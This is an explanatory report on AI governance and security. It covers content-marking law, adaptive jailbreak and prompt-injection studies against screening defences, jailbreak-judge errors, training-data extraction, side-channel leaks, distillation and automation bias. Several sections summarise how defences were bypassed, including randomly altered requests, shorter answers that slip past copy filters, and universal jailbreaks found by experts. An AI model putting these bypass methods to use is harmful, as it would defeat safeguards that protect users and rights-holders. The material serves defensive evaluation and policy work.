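Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can read, as far as this is technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, with an extension to 2 December for systems already on the market. Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Such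 text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

The Commission published its voluntary code in June 2026 to help firms comply. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) says that no single technique currently meets the Act's four requirements of effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) says that providers will in most cases have to combine at least two methods: signed, time-stamped metadata where the format allows it, and an imperceptible watermark. Text under 200 tokens is exempt from the watermark, which makes sense because the statistical test for detecting it weakens quickly below that length.

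California's AI Transparency Act took effect in early August 2026. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) reports that an amendment signed on 30 September removed the Act's threshold of a million monthly users, so it now also covers small providers.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| What providers must mark | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
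| What the mark must show | That AI generated or altered the content | The provider, system and version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content |
| How others can check | Detection tools, under the voluntary code | A free public verification tool |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately (as of August 2026) |

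TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* adds that a provider who licenses its system to others must require them to keep the system's ability to add the hidden mark. This requirement covers businesses that sign a contract, but is hard to enforce against an anonymous person who downloads a model. Large online platforms will have duties too from January 2027. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, says they will have to let users inspect the origin of content directly on the platform. Duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin in 2028.

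Neither law specifies how well a mark must survive editing or attack. Garina notes that the EU has no widely accepted benchmarks yet, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. A provider could therefore report excellent results for cropping and compression even if its mark fails against a determined attacker.

### Signed records for predictions

A decision such as "reject" is too short to hold a watermark, and hiding one in a score would change the score. The firm can instead keep a signed record with each prediction, as C2PA allows for files that can't contain their own records. For the applicant model, the record could include the inputs, a hash of the model file, the score, the threshold, the decision and a time stamp.

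Suppose the firm rejects an applicant in March, and she complains in September, after the firm has retrained the model six times. An auditor can find the archived model with the matching hash and run it on the recorded inputs. If it returns the recorded score of 41%, the firm didn't make up the score afterwards. The auditor can then compare the inputs with her résumé. If the record lists three years of experience and the résumé lists 13, the program made the mistake when it extracted the data. If the inputs are right, the dispute is about the model itself, and the signature doesn't show whether the model was fair.

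A language model is harder to audit in this way. The firm would have to record the full prompt, the answer and the sampling settings. The record would prove what the model answered, but the auditor might be unable to reproduce the answer because the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model.

Time stamps also help a buyer check a supplier's claims. A supplier could claim after the fact that its model had predicted 90% of a plant's pump failures. Forecasts with time stamps from before the failures are better evidence, unless the supplier signed many contradictory ones and showed only those that came true. To prevent this, each record can include the hash of the one before it, so that removing a record breaks the chain. The plant's 9,600 forecasts a day, at one kilobyte each, would total about 3.5 gigabytes a year, and one outside time stamp on the last record of each day would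 cover all of that day's forecasts.

The applicant model's records need more care because they contain personal details. The firm can build the chain from hashes alone and store the details separately, so that it can delete an applicant's data without breaking the chain. But if the details are only a few simple fields, someone could recover them by hashing every likely combination until one matched. The firm should therefore add a long random number to each applicant's details before hashing them, and delete that number along with the details.

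## Does screening hold against people who adapt to it?

Companies that screen prompts and outputs argue that layers of safeguards make an attack too slow and expensive for most people, though they don't claim to stop every attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that severe harm takes several successful steps, so someone who gets past one safeguard still faces the rest. Engineers such as Willison, who prefer to limit a system's permissions, reply that a learned filter will eventually fail against anyone who studies it. A firm that trusts screening might put a good classifier in front of its assistant and let the assistant send email. Without that trust, the firm has to restrict the assistant as if the classifier weren't there.

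Screening classifiers are predictive models. Attackers have more room to evade them than to evade the pump model, because a request can be worded in countless ways while the pump model takes only a few readings. The dispute is about whether screening works against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attack against it.

### What happened to image classifiers

Researchers had the same dispute over image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with small changes to a picture. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke published defences, including those from top conferences. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered pictures, because an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. Adversarial training held up better, but only against the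 kinds of change used in training.

Nasr and colleagues think researchers have forgotten this lesson with language models. Many test their defences on a fixed list of old attack prompts, or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. A defence can score well on such a test simply because nobody designed the attacks to defeat it.

Fixed tests also stop being informative once models pass them. In OpenAI's test of known prompt injections in connected services, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored the maximum of 1.000. On stronger attacks on search and function calls, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. OpenAI has since added an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which learns to invent new attacks by playing against a defending model.

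### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published or commercial defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four kinds of attacker: programs that calculate changes from a model's internals, programs that learn from rewards, programs that search by trial and error, and more than 500 people in an online competition. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences.

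| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% against the first two, 98% against RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
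| Hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed Data Sentinel in every case; 95% against MELON |

In their original evaluations, most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Keeping a defence secret didn't help much. The search program succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of how MELON worked.

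An outsider might lack the programs' ample computing power and the search program's access to each detector's confidence score. But the human competitors, with only limited information and feedback, together broke every defence they tried. In a set of scenarios that both attempted, the search program succeeded in 69% and the competitors collectively succeeded in all of them, though a single competitor might do much worse.

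Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can fail rather than how much effort it takes to break. Their results are therefore strong evidence against claims of near-zero risk, but weaker evidence against the claim that screening makes attacks difficult. They themselves call detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### What bounty hunters found at Anthropic

Anthropic has the most detailed evidence in favour of screening. It paid outsiders to find a jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five questions.

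| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The counts are small enough for chance to matter: at the first system's rate, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate, which is firmer evidence of improvement. The comparison is not exact, though, because Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

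Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, but the person who found its one vulnerability needed only 30. The 30-hour figure is a better guide to how long an attack would take a skilled individual.

A bounty programme can also miss universal jailbreaks. No bounty hunter got all eight answers from the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

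### How many hours an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The experts had found one for every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The experts broke the older system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the newer. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

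Protection varies widely, even within one model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes a model that took the institute's team about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He thinks this explains why public impressions conflict. A company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse on the same day somebody posts a toxic answer from that model.

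Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A firm therefore can't assume a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

More recently, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step agent tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

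Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The security vendor Penligent reports that the institute's experts still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. This fits Nasr and colleagues' finding that people discover attacks that automated searches miss.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company ran these tests itself, and they measure the model's refusals, not how long an expert would need to defeat the whole system.

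Attack time, which Davies calls "a pretty rough metric", can fall even if the safeguard doesn't change. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the next attack may take much less expert time.

### Why both sets of results can be true

Nasr and colleagues did not test Anthropic's classifiers. Three of their four detectors were small models, and they looked for hidden instructions, which often seem innocent out of context. A request to delete a file, for example, could be an attack or a routine task, depending on the email it appears in. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are easier to recognise, and Anthropic's classifier can use the whole exchange to do so.

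Account bans can also make screening harder to defeat. Someone trying to jailbreak a hosted chatbot needs an account, and some providers ban people who repeatedly trigger their safeguards. Suppose a provider closes an account after 20 flagged attempts, and an attacker needs 2,000 attempts to perfect a jailbreak. If the classifier flags nearly every failure, the attacker will need about 100 accounts.

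Banning accounts does less against prompt injection. When an attacker emails instructions to a company's AI assistant, the flagged account belongs to the employee who asked the assistant a question, so a ban would punish the victim. The attacker might test the instructions on a personal subscription, where the provider has some chance of noticing, but could also send each new version straight to the company.

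The two kinds of attacker also differ in how often they need to succeed. An unreliable jailbreak may be useless to a novice trying to make a weapon, but someone stealing a personnel file needs to succeed only once. A successful jailbreak isn't always dangerous, though. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its tests measure whether the model complies, not whether its answer is accurate or usable by a novice.

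### When the judge is wrong

Researchers test so many prompts that they usually have another model judge which attacks succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of these judges with human labels. JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately, agreed with the human labels most often. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, agreed with them much less often.

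One of Mu's datasets contains 330 answers, none of them outright refusals. People labelled 73 of these answers as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's judge matched the human labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it labelled successful had the same human label. These figures imply that it correctly identified 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted 30 failures as successes, which would give a success rate of 26% instead of 22%.

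The two kinds of error mostly cancel out in this example, but they won't for a very strong or very weak defence. If s is the true success rate, r the share of successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it counts as successes, then

reported success rate = r × s + f × (1 − s)

The table applies the error rates from Mu's 330 answers to three true success rates, assuming that the judges would err at the same rates on other attacks.

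| True success rate | Reported by JADES | Reported by JailbreakBench's judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 12% |
| 22% | 23% | 26% |
| 90% | 83% | 69% |

A poor judge makes strong defences look weaker and weak ones look stronger. An automated attack that is rewarded whenever the judge reports success may also learn to fool the judge instead of the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so false successes can't explain their high success rates. Testers should also check a sample of the reported failures, which may include successes that the judge missed.

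Mu used only English data. JADES and one of the two datasets come from the same developers, which might favour JADES as a judge, although it also came first on the other dataset.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose two screens each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first misses 100. If the second screen's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all attacks get past both. But if the second misses half of those 100, 50 attacks get through, or 5%.

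For two screens with the same miss rate m, the general formula is

share that gets past both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the screens always miss the same attacks.

| Correlation between misses | Share of attacks that gets past both screens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.44 (half the misses are shared) | 5% |
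| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two screens' misses nearly doubles the number of successful attacks. A third screen with the same weakness as the first two would do little, because the 50 attacks that got past both of them would get past it as well.

Adaptive attackers look for prompts that both screens miss. They can start with a prompt that gets past one screen and keep changing it until it also gets past the other. Anthropic's evidence that its two stages make different mistakes is limited because it comes from earlier attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined.

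OpenAI's argument about a chain of steps also depends on the steps being independent. If an attacker needs ten forbidden answers and has a separate 50% chance of getting each one, they will get all ten once in 1,024 tries on average. But a universal jailbreak may work on all ten questions, so the chance of getting all ten answers could be close to the chance of finding that jailbreak.

Layers are more likely to fail independently if they use different evidence. A rule that blocks email to outsiders, for example, works however the attacker words the request. A limit on flagged attempts also helps, because it uses the account's history as well as the latest message. For the same reason, a classifier adds more to a system like CaMeL than to another classifier trained on similar examples.

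### A test for one deployment

An operator can test whether its system depends on screening. Suppose a firm wants its assistant to read incoming mail and send replies. The firm could hire testers, tell them how every defence works, and have them try to get a dummy personnel file sent outside the firm. The testers should attack the complete system, with the same feedback and account limits a real attacker would face, and people should check the results.

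The firm should run the test once with the classifier switched off and once with it on, using comparable groups of testers.

| Classifier off | Classifier on | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the file out | Nobody gets the file out | Treat the classifier as an extra precaution |
| Somebody gets the file out | Nobody gets the file out | Recognise that security depends on the classifier, and repeat the test whenever the model, the classifier or the known attacks change |
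| Somebody gets the file out | Somebody gets the file out | Remove a permission, such as sending mail to unknown addresses |

The number of testers limits what the firm can conclude. If 20 people each spend 40 hours and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar people who could succeed in that time is about 14%. With 60 testers, the limit falls to about 5%. Neither figure applies to attackers with more skill or time.

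The comparison is different for a public chatbot that might explain how to make a weapon, because the answer itself does the harm and there is no outgoing connection to remove. The provider has to compare the time experts need to defeat the screening with the time real attackers could spend, and with the time the provider needs to find and fix a jailbreak. Delaying attackers has some value even if the screening eventually fails. The UK AI Security Institute expects dangerous capabilities to become cheaper to reproduce in other models, and argues that strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and defenders time to prepare.

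## How much do outputs and interactions leak in practice?

An attacker can also use a jailbreak to recover text that a model memorised during training. To guard against such leaks, VaultGemma's developers accepted performance about five years behind that of ordinary models. The opposing view is that confidential data mostly leaks in more ordinary ways, such as through unprotected databases and carelessly shared links, and that a firm should fix those before paying for privacy in training. Which view is right depends on how much text people have recovered from models, and on the access and money they needed to do it.

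### Whole books from commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer roughly matched the real text, they kept asking for more without supplying anything else from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. The researchers had to jailbreak the other two by submitting many randomly altered versions of the request.

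They counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words, to exclude chance resemblances. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
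| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorised more, since it sometimes complied with a request it had earlier refused.

Some of the services had filters against copied text, which the researchers got past partly by asking for shorter answers. A filter that checks each answer separately can easily miss a book extracted in 480 pieces, as this one was from Claude. To catch this, an operator would have to add up the matches over a whole conversation or account.

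The risk to most training data is much lower than these figures suggest. Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised by another model, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. There is also little reason to spend $120 extracting a novel that any bookshop sells, although its publisher could reasonably object. To extract a private letter, an attacker would need to know how it begins, and the model would need to have memorised it even though it probably appeared only once or twice in training.

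Open models have no filter to get past. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of the same 304-page book from a short snippet of its opening.

### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference reveals only whether a record was in a model's training data, and it has worked poorly on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried LiRA, one of the best attacks, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The attacker trains many reference models, some on data that includes the record and some on data that doesn't, and measures each model's loss on the record. If the target model's loss resembles the losses of the models trained on the record, the attacker guesses that the target was trained on it too.

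The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured the attack's success by the AUC, which is the probability that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For models of various sizes trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Increasing the number of reference models from 128 to 256 barely helped.

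If an attack's scores for training records and other records followed bell curves of equal width, an attack with an AUC of 0.7 would catch about 6% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At the same false-positive rate, VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 allows an attack to catch up to 7.4%. On this rough calculation, ordinary training already keeps the attack's average success within that limit. The guarantee still matters for unusually exposed records, whose higher risk an average can hide.

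Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8. Many of them compared training texts with texts written after the model's training ended, so their attacks may only have detected which texts were newer.

Membership inference works better when a model has trained on the same text more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. They also found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how vulnerable it was to membership inference, so a developer can't infer one risk from a test of the other. Their largest model is far smaller than today's commercial ones, which may behave differently.

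### Small predictive models

LiRA is hard to run against language models because training each reference model takes a lot of compute, but an attacker could train 128 reference models for a logistic regression on a laptop. Predictive models also tend to train on small datasets in many passes, which the two-pass experiment suggests is riskier. Hayes and colleagues note that attacks with reference models have already succeeded in smaller settings.

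To attack the applicant model with LiRA, an outsider would still need the model's confidence score for a particular résumé, similar résumés for training the reference models, and the target résumé itself. Someone with all this already knows nearly everything about the applicant except whether the firm trained the model on that résumé. That fact matters much less for a job applicant than for a patient in a study of one disease.

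There appear to be no well-documented thefts of this kind from deployed predictive models. The real attacks on Gmail's spam filter and ID.me's face recognition aimed to corrupt or fool a model, not to recover its training data. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a membership inference attack can consist entirely of ordinary-looking queries and the victim may never learn of it.

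### Memorised pictures

Research on image generators began with heavily duplicated pictures. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, report that *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) tested Stable Diffusion with captions from the 350,000 most duplicated training examples. The researchers generated 500 pictures per caption, 175 million in total, and confirmed 94 copies of training images. For Google's larger Imagen model, they found copies for 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated prompts. That rate is much higher, but the smaller set also contained only the most heavily duplicated examples.

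Sharma and Martiniani found a way to recover training pictures from a model without using captions. They repeatedly add noise to a picture and have the model remove it. Sometimes the same picture keeps returning for thousands of rounds, which suggests that the model has memorised it. They used this method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to recover logos, product photographs and room scenes that online shops use to display artwork, and then found close matches on the web. All their experiments took less than 1,000 hours on a single graphics processor. The method requires control over the noise, so it works on a downloaded model but not on a service that accepts only prompts.

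A generated picture can resemble a training picture simply because both are typical. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, test for this by mixing the training pictures with pictures that the model never saw. They shuffle the labels "training" and "unseen" B times and measure each time how much closer the generated pictures are to the "training" group. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels) / (1 + B)

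If the model has copied particular training pictures, the true labels should score higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. With 199 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.005. An older test wrongly indicated copying in 10 of 24 generators that had copied essentially nothing. Testing a count of near-duplicates against the shuffles gave no false positives on the same 24.

The same researchers trained small generators on datasets of different sizes, using the same number of training steps for each. The model trained on 100 pictures copied them in 483 of its 500 samples. The model trained on 500 pictures made 103 copies, the one trained on 1,000 made two, and the one trained on 50,000 made none. A firm that trains a generator on a few hundred photographs of its staff should therefore expect the generator to reproduce some of those photographs.

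Majhi and Bagchi also rechecked 61 pictures that a benchmark lists as memorised by Stable Diffusion. They confirmed 36 with a method that limits the expected share of false findings to at most 5%. Random changes to the prompt hid two-thirds of the 36 from their test, and optimising the prompt's embedding hid all of them, although the hidden pictures may still be in the model.

An investigator may need to know whether a leaked picture came from a model or a stolen file. *MGI* (2026) tested a method that looks for the faint traces generation leaves, using 169 memorised pictures from the image generator RAR-XXL. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the method had a true-positive rate of 93.5%, compared with at most 3.0% for earlier methods.

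### Topics that show through encryption

Some leaks don't involve the training data at all. Encryption hides the words of a chatbot's answer, but the size of each message remains visible:

encrypted size = text size + constant

Most chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore observe the sizes of these pieces and the delays between them. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to guess a conversation's topic from these sizes and delays. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering, using 100 different wordings, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions.

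For 17 models, the researchers project that an eavesdropper could identify 20% of the conversations on that topic without any false alarms, even if only one in 10,000 conversations was about it. Microsoft (2025), where both researchers work, cautions that the volume and diversity of the data limit these projections. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.026%. At that rate, the eavesdropper would get about 2.6 false alarms and an average of 0.2 correct flags per 10,000 conversations, so only about 7% of the flags would be right. A government looking for dissidents might still find such a list of suspects useful.

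OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, while some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft pad each message with text of random length. In McDonald and Bar Or's test, this lowered the attack's score, which combines precision and the share of target conversations caught, only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk to its own service, which is plausible but not certain. The attack scored a similar 93.4% against one service without padding, where its projected precision was 100% for an eavesdropper who wanted to catch 5% of the target conversations but only 2.3% for one who wanted 10%.

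Providers can also send several tokens at a time, which worked well for most models, or insert dummy messages, which typically doubles or triples traffic. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone has used the attack outside the laboratory, though an eavesdropper who only records traffic would leave little evidence.

Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* describes a similar leak in systems that speed up a model by guessing several tokens ahead. The attack identified the user's query from a set of 50 more than 75% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

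A language model's predictions can also leak this way. McDonald and Bar Or cite research in which the total length of an answer, estimated from the response time, revealed the predicted class. Suppose the language model that screens résumés writes 200 words to explain each rejection but one word to advance an applicant. Someone watching the network could tell the two apart without decrypting anything. A scoring model that always returns a number in a fixed-size message doesn't have this problem.

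### Conversations left in the open

Reading other people's conversations sometimes takes no technical skill. In mid-2025, ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link began to appear in Google's search results. The users had ticked an option to make the link discoverable, but some had apparently not understood what it did. OpenAI soon withdrew the option. Search engines also listed hundreds of thousands of conversations with Grok, whose share button created a public web page. Earlier that year, the security company Wiz had found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing more than a million log entries, including chats.

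These failures exposed exact words, often with personal details, and nobody had to attack a model. Training the models privately would not have reduced the leaks. The remedies are ordinary measures, such as making links private by default, telling search engines not to list shared pages, and putting a password on the database.

The model can also leak information by repeating part of its input to the wrong person. Liao and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of situations where people would not, and ChatGPT did so in 57%. Both models are old, but the same kind of leak is possible whenever a company assistant can search documents that the employee using it isn't allowed to see.

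### Copying a model through its answers

The largest reported case involves copying a model's abilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can transfer some of the original's abilities but doesn't recover its parameters.

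This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't check the logs behind it. The company says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It competes with the three developers and uses the case to argue for export controls it already supported. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) presents the claims as Anthropic's, and Lichtenberg (2026) places them in a long debate about the line between fraud and normal industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method but says these developers broke its terms and regional restrictions.

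If the figures are right, a limit on each account can do little to prevent copying. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Anthropic says that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic now looks for similar prompts and coordinated timing across many accounts, checks some types of customer more strictly and shares signs of distillation with other companies. These measures can make copying slower and more expensive, but the provider must identify copiers before it can withhold answers from them.

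### Where the leaks came from

| Case | Access and cost | What came out | Source of the leak | Control most likely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | An ordinary account and up to about $120 for the novel | Long passages, sometimes nearly a whole book | Model | Deduplication before training, and a filter that adds up matches over a conversation |
| Pictures from Stable Diffusion | The model file and less than 1,000 hours of computing | Logos, product pictures and stock scenes | Model | Deduplication before training |
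| Membership in a language model's data | The loss on each record and about 128 reference models | A weak guess about each record | Model | Differential privacy, or fewer passes over the data |
| Whisper Leak | A view of the network and a classifier trained on about 21,700 queries | The topic of some conversations | Service | Padding, or sending several tokens at a time |
| Shared chats | A search engine | Complete conversations | Service | Private links by default |
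| Distillation | About 24,000 accounts, according to Anthropic | Training material for a rival model | The model's normal answers | Identity checks and detection across accounts, though these may only slow it down |

The easiest way to get recent, private text was through the service. EchoLeak would also have exposed current company files through an assistant with access to them. The attacks on models needed more work and mostly recovered material that was already public or heavily duplicated. This evidence supports spending on access rights and logs first if a company rents a language model for its assistant, since it can't change how the supplier trained the model.

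The case for differential privacy is much stronger when an organisation trains a model itself on a small, sensitive dataset. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 patient letters over several passes meets most of the conditions that made leaks worse in these experiments. Before letting outsiders query the model, it should at least remove duplicates from the training data, plant test records there, and check whether the finished model leaks them. If being in the dataset would reveal a diagnosis, the hospital has good reason to train with differential privacy as well, despite its drawbacks.

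Both organisations can also reduce what they store. A company whose assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day holds 365,000 if it keeps them for a year, but only 30,000 if it deletes them after 30 days. Deletion costs almost nothing, and it limits the damage from a leak whether the cause is a stolen password, an open database or an undiscovered flaw.

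## Do people catch wrong outputs before acting on them?

The last control before someone acts on a wrong output is usually a person, such as the engineer who approves a repair or the recruiter who reads the shortlist. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret an output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

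There are good reasons to have a person check an AI system's outputs. An engineer may know that a contractor replaced a pump's bearing yesterday, even if the repair isn't in the records yet. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can adapt to different social contexts, answer for a decision and give reasons that others can challenge. A person can also stop a process because something looks odd, whereas a fixed rule covers only the failures its writer anticipated. But reviewers can stop a wrong output only if they notice that it is wrong.

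### Biased advice in a hiring experiment

Wilson and colleagues tested reviewers on a task much like the applicant model's. They gave 528 people in the US four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three candidates to interview. One candidate was plainly unqualified. The other four had work histories that earlier volunteers had rated about equally good. Two of these four were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. Participants first chose without AI, then saw simulated AI recommendations with varying amounts of racial bias.

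For high-status jobs, participants picked a mostly white shortlist 49% of the time without AI, 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on real language models, they did so 75% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which the AI favoured white candidates. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices.

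Because the candidates were equally good, no single shortlist was a mistake. The bias appeared only across many decisions, so a recruiter who checks one shortlist at a time has little chance of catching it. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, but professionals did no better in a European Commission experiment. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair.

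People also miss errors in cases that have a right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

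*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that found much less harm. Pathologists saw a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the researchers counted 12 cases of harm from adopting one. The radiologists had first received ten correct suggestions, meant to build their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. The wrong predictions in the pathology trial were the model's own errors, and some may have been on slides that the pathologists would have misread anyway.

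### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals have years of experience with a predictive model that needs human review. In 2018, Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

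Reviewing alerts carefully can't catch sepsis cases that never triggered one. Staff also often suspected sepsis already when they received an alert. The alerts identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

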